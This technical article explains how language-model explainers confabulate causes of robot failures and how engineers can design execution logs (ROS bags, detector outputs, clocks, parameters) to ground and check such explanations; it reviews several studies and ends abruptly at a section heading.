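# Confabulated explanations of robot failures, and how to tie them to execution logs

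## What a confabulated failure explanation is

A confabulated explanation of a robot failure is an account that sounds right and is presented as true, but cites events or causes absent from the robot's actual processing. Engineers now often use language models to answer people's questions about what a robot did and why. The answers are fluent even when the evidence behind them is poor, and people use them to decide which part to repair or how far to trust the robot with the next job.

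*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, running errands in a studio apartment. When sent to fetch coffee, the robot never set off, because it was on its charger and charging disables autonomous navigation. One explainer (a program that turns a question and some evidence into an explanation) wrote, "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation." Another explainer, given the same recording, also gave the charger as the reason, but it falsely added that the plan had been wrong because the robot had tried to go straight to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen.

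The longer answer is hard to grade because it contains both the root cause (the earliest fault whose removal would have prevented the failure) and a false claim. Love and colleagues therefore mark the two separately. An engineer who believes the whole answer will correctly unplug the robot, but will then look for a bug in a planner that works.

### The robot, its log and the explainer

A modular robot divides its work among separate programs. Perception modules turn camera images and laser scans into simple facts, such as where a nearby person is or where the robot is on a map. A planner turns a request into a sequence of skills. The TIAGo robot's four skills were driving to a room, speaking, asking a human for help, and recommending a pizza from the available ingredients. A skill can have several stages. To ask for help, the robot has to detect someone, approach them, make the request, and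 confirm that they did it. Lower-level controllers convert a planned path into wheel speeds. Each part can fail while the rest work normally, and a person waiting in the living room for coffee can't tell which one failed.

The execution log is the time-stamped record the robot keeps as it runs: messages between modules, sensor readings, detections, commands, and the status of each module. For the coffee errand, it might hold the user's request, the plan that followed a second later, the command to drive, a reading that shows the charger connected, and a "failed" status for the navigation skill. Love and colleagues saved their runs in the recording format of ROS, a common software framework for robots, so that they could replay one run for several explainers. A log holds only what somebody arranged to record, so the charger reading will be missing if nobody set the robot to store it.

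The language model usually writes the explanation as the last step, although some robots also use one for planning. One explainer in the study gave a model the user's instruction, the plan, the status of each skill and the question, and the model wrote the answer. The version that added the false planning mistake ran an explainer for every module and had a model merge the results, whereas HEXAR itself selects only the relevant explainer.

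In the cases above, the language model explains another system's behavior from its records. A model can also explain its own choices, as when someone asks a chatbot why it gave a certain answer, or asks a robot controlled directly by a neural network why it reached for the wrong cup. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such accounts self-explanations. They argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, though how far models can introspect is still being studied. A model explaining another system, by contrast, may find the evidence it needs in that system's records.

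The two arrangements differ in their evidence, and it matters little whether the robot and the explainer use the same model. Love and colleagues used one model, phi4, for every language-model task in the robot's application and in its explainers. An explainer that receives a plan as text is still reading a record, even if another run of the same model wrote the plan.

### World, log and processing

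One can compare an explanation with three things: the world around the robot, the log, and the processing that produced the behaviour. An explanation can easily match one of these and not the others. Suppose a delivery robot halts in a corridor and the explainer outputs "I stopped because a person stepped in front of me." The explainer could produce that sentence in any of the following six situations.

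| What happened | Person there? | Detection in the log? | Did a detection cause the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector registers a person and a safety rule halts the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The detector mistakes a coat stand for a person and the rule halts the robot | No | Yes | Yes |
| The detector registers a person, but an overheated motor had already cut out | Yes | Yes | No |
| The detector misses a person, and a lost network connection halts the robot | Yes | No | No |
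| A detection halts the robot, but nobody had switched on logging for detections | Yes | No | Yes |
| The corridor is empty and a lost network connection halts the robot | No | No | No |

In the coat stand case, the sentence is false about the corridor but right about the robot, and it points the engineer to the part that needs work. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) imagines a similar case with people. Sylvia picks one of four identical pairs of stockings because she believes it is the brightest. She is wrong about the stockings but correctly explains why she chose them. Roberto picks the same pair because it is furthest to the right, but says he chose it for its brightness, so he is wrong about both the stockings and his reason.

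Three terms distinguish these comparisons. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a listener or resembles the reasons a person would give. A claim is *grounded* if someone can trace it to a particular record in the log. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the behaviour. The coat-stand explanation is therefore grounded and faithful, though false about the world. In the case of the overheated motor, the claim that a person was present is grounded, but the explanation is unfaithful. With logging switched off, the explanation is faithful but nobody can verify it, so it is not much more useful to an investigator than a guess. Plausibility also depends on the listener. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may catch flawed reasoning in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing, and the same presumably applies to a robot's technician and its owner.

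Other authors use these words differently. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap in LLM-Assisted Immersive Scene* (2026) cites a classification in which a "faithfulness" error is a departure from the user's input or from earlier text. By this definition, a summary that sticks closely to the log is faithful even if the log omits the real cause. The paper also cites a more useful distinction between output that contradicts its source and output that the source can neither support nor contradict. For example, the log contradicts a claim that the robot saw someone if the detector ran throughout and returned nothing, but the claim is merely unsupported if nobody kept the detector's output. An investigator should treat these two cases differently.

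*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measures the gap between success and explanation in a task outside robotics. A language model chose compiler settings to make programs run faster and stated why each change should help. On one program, the model's stated aim was to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran faster, by about 1.3 per cent at best, but the miss rate stayed between about 22.17 and 22.18 per cent, so the stated cause was wrong. Across the whole compiler task, the model's changes helped 72 per cent of the time, while its stated mechanism matched the measurements 41 per cent of the time. Chacón Sartori estimates an uncertainty of 10 to 15 points for such figures. Even a match does not prove that the stated mechanism caused the speedup, since a measurement can change by coincidence.

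### Four kinds of invented content

The simplest kind is the hallucinated perceptual event, meaning a sighting, sound or contact that no sensor or detector recorded. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of models that describe video, describes cases in which a model infers an action from an object in view, without any motion to support it, or infers a typical event from the background alone. Similarly, a model given a picture of a robot beside a dropped cup could report that someone bumped into the robot.

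Explanations can also contain invented internal faults, such as a planning error, a sensor timeout or a lost position on the map. The false half of the coffee answer is an example. A layperson can look down the corridor to see whether anyone is there, but cannot inspect a planner.

Intentions are harder to identify because the same movement can serve many purposes. In a simulated rescue task in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an engineer's move east is consistent with both a policy of exploring rooms first and a policy of clearing rubble first. An explainer that names one of these purposes is guessing unless the record also shows which goal was active.

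In the remaining kind, every event is real but the causal link between them is false, as with the overheated motor. People make the same error. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier in which people had to bring together two hanging cords. The solution was to swing one like a pendulum, and Maier hinted at it by setting a cord in motion, as if by accident. Some subjects first saw a weight twirling on a cord, a hint that Maier had established was no help. All of them credited this useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part. Both hints had been given, so a full record of events in the room would not have exposed the mistake. Exposing it required a comparison with people who had seen only the useless hint.

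A single answer can mix these kinds. The coffee answer invents a fault and then gives it as a further reason for the missing coffee, so it also contains a false causal link. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of language models that act through tools or other modules, instead sorts errors by the part of the agent where they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication. Sorting by what the explanation claims is more practical for someone checking a doubtful explanation, because they don't yet know where the error arose but can use the claim to decide which record to look for.

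### Why "confabulation" and not "lie"

A liar says something they believe is false in order to mislead, and nothing in the coffee case suggests that the model had the right account of the plan and withheld it. "Hallucination", the usual word for false output from a language model, can be confusing in robotics because it suggests faulty perception, and the robot's perception may have been working well.

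Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that patients produce without any intention to deceive. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with memory impairments after frontal brain damage, who has been married for thirty years and has four children. He says he has been married for four months and, when asked how he already has four children, explains that they are adopted. The second false claim makes the first seem plausible, and he is sincere about both. Such accounts can be hard to spot. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient waiting for a brain scan who told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a sick friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed he had problems too. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

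Bortolotti quotes a definition by the psychologists Max Coltheart and Martha Turner that carries over well to explainers. A person confabulates when they don't have the answer to a question about themselves and, without intending to deceive, offer one instead of saying "I don't know". The answer need not be false. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, likewise holds that a memory is confabulated because it lacks a proper causal history, so it could be true by luck. For robot failures, the narrower sense, in which the cited event or cause is absent from the processing, is easier to apply. A lucky guess then counts as ungrounded but not as confabulated. Usage of the word also varies within AI. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist whatever one changes when running the model. The false planning mistake might fall outside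 that definition, since HEXAR's correct answer also came from phi4.

The comparison with healthy people rests mostly on work by Nisbett and Wilson. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation report what they judge to be a plausible cause of such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of how they chose.

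I think their study of judgements about a job applicant is better evidence because of its design.

Subjects read an applicant's file, rated her on four qualities, and said how much details such as a spilled cup of coffee had influenced each rating. Observers who had never read the file guessed the same influences, and the two groups' answers correlated at .77 to .99. Both groups were accurate about the ratings of intelligence, but for the other three qualities the subjects' reports had little or no positive relation to the real effects. So the subjects were sometimes right, but no more often than outsiders with a general idea of what influences people. We can apply the same standard to a model that explains robot failures. If it could have written the explanation without the log, the explanation is not evidence that the log supports it.

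Nisbett and Wilson admitted weaknesses in their studies, including that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. More recent work suggests that people know a good deal about some of their choices, at least in controlled settings. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had mattered. These reports correlated with the weights inferred from the choices at an average of 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

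The analogy with language models has limits. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that patients who confabulate feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. A model's confident sentence is not evidence that it has such a feeling, and models often don't resist correction. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models tend to agree with the user, so a challenged model may abandon a true claim as readily as a false one. The mechanisms also differ, so a finding about brain damage or shoppers cannot establish how a model arrived at its output.

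The roles also differ, because Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were explaining themselves, whereas a model that reads a robot's log is closer to their observers. Whether the model can introspect doesn't affect whether it explains the robot correctly. Bortolotti stresses that people who confabulate typically lack the information they would need to give an accurate explanation. But the explainer in the coffee case had the recording, and engineers can often arrange for the next run to store information that an explanation needs and the recording lacks.

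## How invented causes get into an explanation, and why listeners miss them

A language model writes an explanation by continuing its prompt with probable text. If the prompt shows what happened, the probable continuation is usually also true. Otherwise, the model tends to give a cause that is common in such situations, and the explanation reads just as well as a true one. A false cause can also come from the user's question, from material unrelated to the failure, or from another program that misdescribed the scene before the model started its explanation.

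### Filling gaps with what usually happens

Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of gap-filling, because they wrote their agents' policies (the rules that choose an action in each state) by hand and so knew what each agent was pursuing. In their simulated disaster site, a grid of 20 rooms, a medic can rescue victims and an engineer can clear rubble, which may hide a victim. Under the Search policy, agents visit every room before going back for rubble and victims. Under Rescue, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under Fixed, they ignore both and walk a set pattern.

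The explainer never sees these rules. Instead, the method trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, to copy the policy's behaviour:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi^*}\left[\mathcal{L}(s, a, \pi)\right]$$

Here π* is the agent's policy, Π is the set of permitted trees, and L is a penalty for departing from the policy's action a in state s. The training procedure, DAgger, collects states that the tree reaches as well as those the policy reaches, so that the tree's small errors don't accumulate. To explain one action, a program follows the tree from its root to the leaf for the current state and writes each test on the way as a sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The language model receives this path, the action, a description of the environment and three worked examples. A Search agent's path consists mostly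 of tests for unexplored rooms, and a Rescue agent's mostly of tests for rubble. The trees chose the same action as these two policies in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. When the tree and the policy disagree, the system produces no explanation.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler prompts, one containing a sample of the policy's past states and actions and the other containing only the current observation and action. A domain expert graded GPT-4's explanations by hand, 20 for each condition. The most revealing states are ambiguous ones, where a searcher and a rescuer would make the same move now but different moves next. The table gives the share of explanations that named the right strategy.

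| Actual policy | With the decision path | With sampled states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous states | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous states | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 described almost every agent as a rescuer. It scored fairly well when the agent really was rescuing and close to zero otherwise, so the 70 per cent in the top row is not evidence that the model inferred anything from the observation. Testing a robot's explainer only on typical failures risks the same mistake. If people in the corridor cause most of the stops in the test set, an explainer that always blames a person will score well.

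The samples are small but large enough to support the main contrast. Zero correct out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17 per cent, still far below 90. A bigger worry is that the prompts differed in format as well as content. One prompt described the path in sentences, while the other two gave the state as rows of zeros and ones to save space. A model that had trouble reading the rows would also fall back on its default, so the results don't show whether the model failed for that reason or because the prompts lacked the information it needed.

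The 90 per cent also covers only the strategy. In the same ambiguous Search states, path-based explanations named the agent's specific goal 35 per cent of the time. Much of the diagnosis was already in the tree, and the model had to put it into words. The tree copies the agent's actions, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it matches the agent's real decision process. An explanation could therefore be grounded in the tree without being faithful to the policy. The method also needs structured inputs and can't yet work from camera images.

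#### Why raw records can make things worse

Surprisingly, GPT-4 sometimes hallucinated more when given sampled states and actions from past behaviour than when given only the current observation. Zhang and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the model tended to be cautious without these records, making fewer false statements but also giving fewer correct explanations. Records give a model specifics to use, such as room numbers, victims and earlier moves, but don't show which of them mattered, so each detail it includes in an explanation is probably another chance to be wrong.

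A low hallucination count may therefore only mean that the explanations are vague. Good predictions can also mislead, because a model can make them without identifying the agent's strategy. Using sampled records of the Fixed policy, GPT-4 correctly predicted the agent's next move 65 per cent of the time because it picked up a north-south pattern, but it named the strategy in only 5 per cent of cases.

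#### Whether newer models do the same

These results are old. Zhang, Guo and colleagues reported the same accuracy figures in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), under the policy names Explore and Exploit, and an earlier version, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), used GPT-4 throughout. The 2025 paper adds rankings of explanations by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, none of which is a recent model. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the ambiguous states on a newer model, so the 0 per cent shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current systems. Several later experiments are relevant to the underlying tendency.

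One of them disguises the agent's environment. For *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a workshop paper from August 2026, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues trained agents on two simple games that are common in the literature. In Frozen Lake the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and in Lunar Lander it must land a craft without tipping over. The researchers collected 47 failures from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander, and had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explain each one. Then they removed the name "Lunar Lander" from the prompt, reversed the representation of the craft's state, and collected another 132 explanations. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, judging correctness against one written by a human.

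When the game was disguised, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 wrote explanations that were more concise and scored higher for helpfulness, but were less often correct. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure, including correctness. The paper plots these changes and describes them as relatively modest. It interprets them as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 were drawing on memorised knowledge of the game, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more directly on the recorded run.

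That seems plausible, but another explanation is possible. Someone who doesn't know that the object is a landing craft will find it harder to see that tilting is a fault. General knowledge helps with true explanations as well as false ones, so the drop shows that two models depended on it, but doesn't show that they invented causes when they knew the game's name. The disguise may also not have hidden the game well enough, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-5 graded its own output as well as the other models', although one of the researchers reviewed all the judgements and found them mostly reliable.

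Chacón Sartori used a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and checked the results with GPT-5.2. In the compiler task described earlier, the model had only indirect signals about the processor's behaviour. In a companion task, it adjusted the settings for training a small image classifier and could read the errors and gradients directly. Its stated mechanism matched the measurements 90 per cent of the time in the companion task, compared with 41 per cent in the compiler task, but only 60 per cent of its changes to the classifier's settings helped. In one round, it correctly blamed a change of optimiser for unstable training, but after it applied its chosen remedy, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

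Chacón Sartori expresses the difference between the tasks as an "observability gap":

$$\text{Gap}(C, O) = 1 - \frac{I(O;C)}{H(C)}$$

H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes, and I(O;C) is the part of it that the available signals remove. The gap is the fraction that remains, from 0 when the signals settle the cause to near 1 when they are almost useless. The proposal is that a model relies more on its prior knowledge as the gap widens. For instance, a robot log that records only "navigation failed" leaves a wide gap, and a charger reading nearly closes it. The experiment doesn't establish that observability was responsible, because the two tasks also differ in the number of available actions and in how much established folklore exists about them. Varying the signals within one task would be a better test.

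In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) made objects slip from a simulated robot arm's gripper by weakening the grip, increasing the object's weight or reducing friction, so they knew the cause of every failure. A small classifier identified the cause 98.6 per cent of the time from force and gripper readings, but no classifier exceeded about 55 per cent from camera images. The experiment's design partly explains this gap, since none of the three causes is visible before contact.

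Six open vision-language models, which take images and text as input, then diagnosed failures from the camera frames. None did better than a rule that always guesses the most common cause. Yet three of them committed to a cause in nearly every episode under the original prompt, and confidence ratings did not indicate which answers were right. When the models also had the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six beat the rule. These models are fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) similarly reports that a vision-language model was considerably less accurate in every test when it lacked information from the robot's own modules.

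### Questions that presuppose a fault

A user who asks "Why did you drop the cup?" assumes that the robot dropped it. Users can ask such questions after misreading what happened, or when nothing went wrong. Love and colleagues tested cases like this, including one in which the robot drove normally but the user still questioned its movements. An explainer that accepts the false premise has to report a fault, and because the log of a successful run doesn't contain one, it has to invent it.

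No published study seems to have given an explainer the same robot failure log twice, once with a neutral question and once with a loaded one. The nearest evidence concerns instructions that assume an object exists.

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models a household task and a text list of the objects in the room, and asked them to write the goals a robot should achieve. The researchers then created 2,574 mismatched prompts in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, by removing an object the task needed, replacing object names with synonyms, mentioning an absent object in passing, or swapping the list for one from an unrelated room. When a needed object is missing, the right response is to produce no goals. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of objects in their outputs that did not exist in the VirtualHome room.

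| Model | Task matches room | Absent object mentioned in passing | Unrelated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 36.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than its predecessor in the unrelated room, and worse with its reasoning mode on (36.0 per cent) than off (18.4 per cent).

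The individual errors look a lot like gap-filling. An instruction to put "the books" in a carton led to goals for two separate books, though the room had none. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing from a laundry task, models tended to invent the machine but not the soap, which suggests that they add whatever is most strongly associated with the task. Some answers made no sense even without invented objects. One output correctly noted that there was no cat to pick up, then made it a goal to pick up some clothes.

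Pointing out the error reduced it but did not eliminate it. Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether three of the smaller models mentioned particular objects that were not in the unrelated room. The models mentioned them in 66 to 71 per cent of checks at first, and in 25 to 42 per cent after feedback that named the invented objects.

It isn't certain how far this applies to explanations. The models had to fill in a structured list of goals, which makes an answer more likely, whereas an explainer can write "I didn't drop it". But many explainers also use fixed fields, and a field labelled "cause of failure" likewise makes them more likely to give a cause.

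Even the order of the options can change a model's answer. Pathak and Krishna allowed their models to answer that the cause "cannot be determined". Moving this option from last to first in the list cut its use from 78–100 per cent to 0–6 per cent in three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they tried. One model then chose the second option in 33 of 35 episodes. A designer who had seen only the original order might have concluded that these models reliably withheld a diagnosis when the cause was unclear. However, two models from the Cosmos family still declined to diagnose slipped objects under all six layouts.

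### Irrelevant context

In ordinary writing, people mention things because they matter, so a model trained on it will probably treat whatever appears in its prompt as relevant, including reports from parts of the robot that had nothing to do with the failure. That may be why the planner was blamed in the coffee errand, where one explainer combined accounts from every module.

As the middle column of the table above shows, mentioning an absent object in passing raised the rate of invented objects from about 4 per cent to more than 25 per cent in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but barely changed it in the Claude and Gemini models. Some of these errors are harmless. One task included a warning not to bump into a printer, although the room had none. The model added a goal of not touching the printer, which Chakraborty and colleagues' measure counts as a hallucination even though it follows the instruction.

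Suntharamoorthy and colleagues tested a larger addition by putting each game's full documentation in the prompt. Average scores fell on all six measures, but mostly on conciseness and following instructions. Correctness fell only slightly overall, and it rose for Llama 3.2, so the documentation mainly made the explanations longer. The documentation was also somewhat relevant, since it described the game the agent was playing. On the published evidence, irrelevant context is a smaller danger than missing evidence, at least for larger models, but nobody seems to have measured its effect with something as long and repetitive as a real robot log.

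### A wrong description upstream

Many explainers work only from a text description of the camera images, written by a separate model called the captioner. If the captioner describes a person in a corridor that was empty, the explainer will repeat the error, and anyone who checks the explanation against the caption will find that the two agree.

In the coat-stand case, the robot's own false detection of a person caused the stop. But if engineers ran a captioner on the saved video afterwards and it mistakenly reported a person, that error played no part in the stop. An explanation that blames the reported person is then a confabulation, even though it traces back to text that looks like a record. A log should therefore distinguish what the robot registered during the run from what another program added later.

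Chakraborty and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much this step matters. They gave three vision-language models a task that mentioned an absent object, and presented the scene as an image, a text list, or both. The absent object appeared in the output in 32 to 47 per cent of checks with the image alone, 30 to 41 per cent with the list alone, and 24 to 36 per cent with both. The list was always correct because it defined which objects counted as present. A real captioner would add mistakes, and the experiment doesn't measure how many would reach the final answer.

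A better captioner wouldn't always solve the problem, because even an accurate caption can leave out the detail that mattered. This can happen with the summaries in REFLECT, a system that condenses a robot's sensor data into text before a language model explains the failure. Some causes also aren't visible on video. "The cup slipped out of the gripper" may describe the video perfectly, but the cause could still be the grip, the cup's weight or the friction.

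### Whether listeners notice

Confabulated explanations would be less of a problem if people reliably spotted them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do with 29 participants, mostly university students, who watched animations of the search-and-rescue agents. In one task, participants predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. In the other, they compared two explanations and rated which was more helpful. In both tasks, they also marked any false information they noticed. The explanations came from the path method, the sampled states and actions, a human expert, or a template that listed the tests on the path.

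The hallucinations that participants marked were not significantly related to the ones actually present (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations, but the sample may have been too small to show an effect. The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.26 to 10, so participants could have been quite good at noticing hallucinations or worse than chance. The study does rule out near-perfect detection, which would have produced a much larger ratio. The participants were mostly students, so the study also can't show how well robot technicians would do.

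The preference result is also null, but it is more informative. Participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those from sampled states and actions (81 comparisons, effect size 0.06, p = 0.28). If the comparisons are treated as independent, the confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.28, which is probably too narrow because each person made several comparisons. This interval allows for a mild preference, but not one as strong as the 0.71 that the same participants showed for path-based explanations over the template. They also preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones.

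Despite this lack of preference, the path-based explanations were much more useful. They raised the odds of predicting the next move correctly by a factor of between 4 and 18, compared with sampled-state explanations, the template or no explanation. (The paper's main text and appendix assign the three ratios to different comparisons, so it is unclear which belongs to which.) A satisfaction survey would have shown almost none of this benefit.

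Interviews suggest one reason is that some participants judged whether an explanation was plausible rather than whether it was right about this agent. They recognised that a sampled-state explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but rated it at least as highly as the other one because it could have been true of a different agent.

People do seem to react when parts of an explanation visibly clash. In *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024) showed 74 people videos of a Pepper robot failing at three tasks. A chair blocked the light switch the robot was meant to press, a book partly hid the remote control it needed for the television, and a plate it expected in a rack was in the sink. Each explanation combined speech, an image with the robot's detections marked, and a written plan. In the contradictory version, the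 robot said it couldn't find the television while the image showed the television with a box around it. In a "dissociated" version, the parts didn't contradict each other but had no obvious connection. Every participant saw one coherent, one contradictory and one dissociated explanation.

The version made no significant difference to whether people thought something had gone wrong (χ² = 4.62, p = 0.33). It did affect whether they found the explanation sufficient (χ² = 34.14, p < 0.001) and correct (χ² = 30.75, p < 0.001), with fairly small effects of 0.28 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pramanick and colleagues report that contradiction contributed most to the doubts about correctness. The analysis is preliminary, and the finding about contradiction needs checking because the figures for the individual conditions are too small to add up to the overall result. The test also treats each person's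 three answers as if they came from different people.

Even if the finding holds, it gives only limited reassurance that listeners will notice invented causes. Participants could spot the contradiction without knowing anything about robots because both parts of it were on the screen. When a language model invents a cause, the rest of its answer is usually consistent with that cause, so listeners have no contradiction to notice.

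Checking an explanation is much easier when you know what really happened. In Love and colleagues' study, three annotators compared each explanation with a statement of what had really happened, and disagreed about whether it contained incorrect facts in only 1.3 per cent of cases. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, and they could have agreed and still been wrong, so an ordinary user with the same information might do less well. But ordinary users rarely have that information, which is why they ask the robot for an explanation.

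## Recording what an explanation will need

Engineers have to decide what to log before they know what will fail or what people will ask, so recording only the events they expect to matter is risky. For this reason, Love and colleagues recommend continuously logging key events in sensing, decision-making and movement.

### What to log

One way to choose is to start from sentences that an explainer might produce and ask which record would settle each of them.

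| Claim in an explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| "My plan left out the kitchen" | The request, every version of the plan, and the status of each skill |
| "I looked for another route" | The result of each behaviour-tree node that ran |
| "I saw someone in the corridor" | Every detector result, with its confidence and the time of the image |
| "My arm stopped short of the cup" | The commanded position and the measured one |
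| "I ran out of time" | The time limit in force during that run |
| "I did this correctly yesterday" | The versions of the software, the neural networks and the map on both days |

A behaviour tree is a tree of conditions and actions that controls a robot. The controller goes through it many times a second, and on each pass, or tick, every node it reaches returns success, failure or running. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation bug that a record of ticks would help to explain. The robot should have replanned its path once a second, but an error in its behaviour tree prevented this. When an obstacle appeared, the robot hesitated for a long time before computing a new path. If the log held only "navigation: running", an explainer would probably blame the obstacle. Most ticks repeat the previous result, so a robot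 can save space by logging only changes, plus a regular message confirming that the tree is still running.

Parameters need logging because they can be the root cause of a failure. Love and colleagues produced some of their test failures by changing settings, such as the time limit for speech, and no sensor reading would have revealed the change. However, a program may not use the value in its settings. In another bug from the 2025 study, a robot's planner applied a scaling factor to its turning radius even though the relevant option was off. Logging important computed values is therefore worthwhile too.

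All these records need a common clock, since explanations depend on the order of events. If the camera computer's clock is half a second ahead of the motor controller's, a detection that caused a stop can appear to follow it. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for robot data recorders, requires each operational record to include the robot's own time in case it differs from the recorder's.

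A wrong timestamp can lead to a wrong explanation. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command stamped 08:40:27.100 sits between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is presumably a copying error, because an earlier "Halt" command has exactly the same timestamp. A program that sorted the log by time would put both commands at the same instant, and an explainer could then blame the robot's halt on conflicting instructions.

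### Where ROS keeps this information

A robot built on ROS runs as a set of separate processes called nodes, which communicate mainly through topics, services and actions. A topic is a named channel to which any node can publish messages, and every subscribed node receives them. Topics suit continuous data such as laser scans and positions. A service handles a single request and reply. An action handles a longer job, such as driving to a room. One node sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. Nodes also have parameters, which other nodes can read or change during a run, and they write log messages, which are short lines of text with a severity level such as "warning".

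Love and colleagues saved their 60 runs as ROS bags, which are files of time-stamped messages, usually from topics an engineer has chosen to record. A bag contains only what nodes publish, so if a planner rejects a route and keeps the reason in memory, the reason is lost. Depending on the ROS version and the recorder's settings, a bag can also lack service calls and the parameter values set before recording began. Saving all parameters and version numbers at the start of every run is a simple precaution.

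Chen and colleagues examined 121 bugs in the interactions between components from ten ROS projects. Eight involved mismatched names. In their example, a laser scanner publishes to a topic called "laser_scan" while the mapping program listens to "scan", so it receives nothing. A recording of "laser_scan" would contain valid scans, and an explainer reading it could wrongly conclude that the mapping program had used them. To prevent this, each module should log which inputs it used, for example by copying their timestamps into its output.

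Other bugs in the study would also leave a misleading log. Two caused robots to ignore users' tasks without any notification. Another reversed the sign of a robot's turning speed, so even an exact copy of the message would give the wrong turning direction. The study covered bugs in robot software, not in recordings, so it doesn't show how often logs mislead in practice.

### Recording that nothing was detected

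Suppose a detector publishes a message only when it detects a person, and the log for a corridor run contains no such messages. The corridor may have been empty, but the detector may also have crashed, the camera may have come unplugged, or the recorder may have subscribed to the wrong topic. The log looks the same in every case, so nobody can tell from it whether the robot checked the corridor and detected no one.

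The detector should publish a result for every image it processes, with an empty list if it detects nothing. A gap in the results then shows when the detector stopped or the recorder lost messages. Each result should include the time of the image, the detector's version and the confidence threshold. Candidates just below the threshold are also worth keeping.

A short calculation shows how much this adds. Let *q* be the probability that the detector was running and its output reached the log, *r* the probability that a running detector reports a person who is there, and *f* the probability that it reports one who isn't. If the log contains no detection, the evidence favours an empty corridor by a factor of

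$$\frac{P(\text{no detection logged} \mid \text{empty})}{P(\text{no detection logged} \mid \text{person})} = \frac{1-qf}{1-qr}$$

For example, if *r* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, the factor is about 20 when the log shows that the detector ran throughout (*q* = 1). It falls to about 4 if there was only an 80 per cent chance that the detector was running and recorded, and to less than 2 if the chance was 50 per cent.

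Even a factor of 20 doesn't prove that the corridor was empty, because the detector can miss people and the camera has a limited view. But the detector's empty results are enough to refute an invented claim that the robot saw someone.

In Love and colleagues' tests, when the TIAGo robot needed help, it sometimes detected nobody, sometimes detected someone who was too far away, and sometimes detected someone too briefly to be sure of them. A log that recorded only "no helper found" would not distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, an explainer needs the distance and duration of each detection and the limits that the robot applied.

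### Failures without an error message

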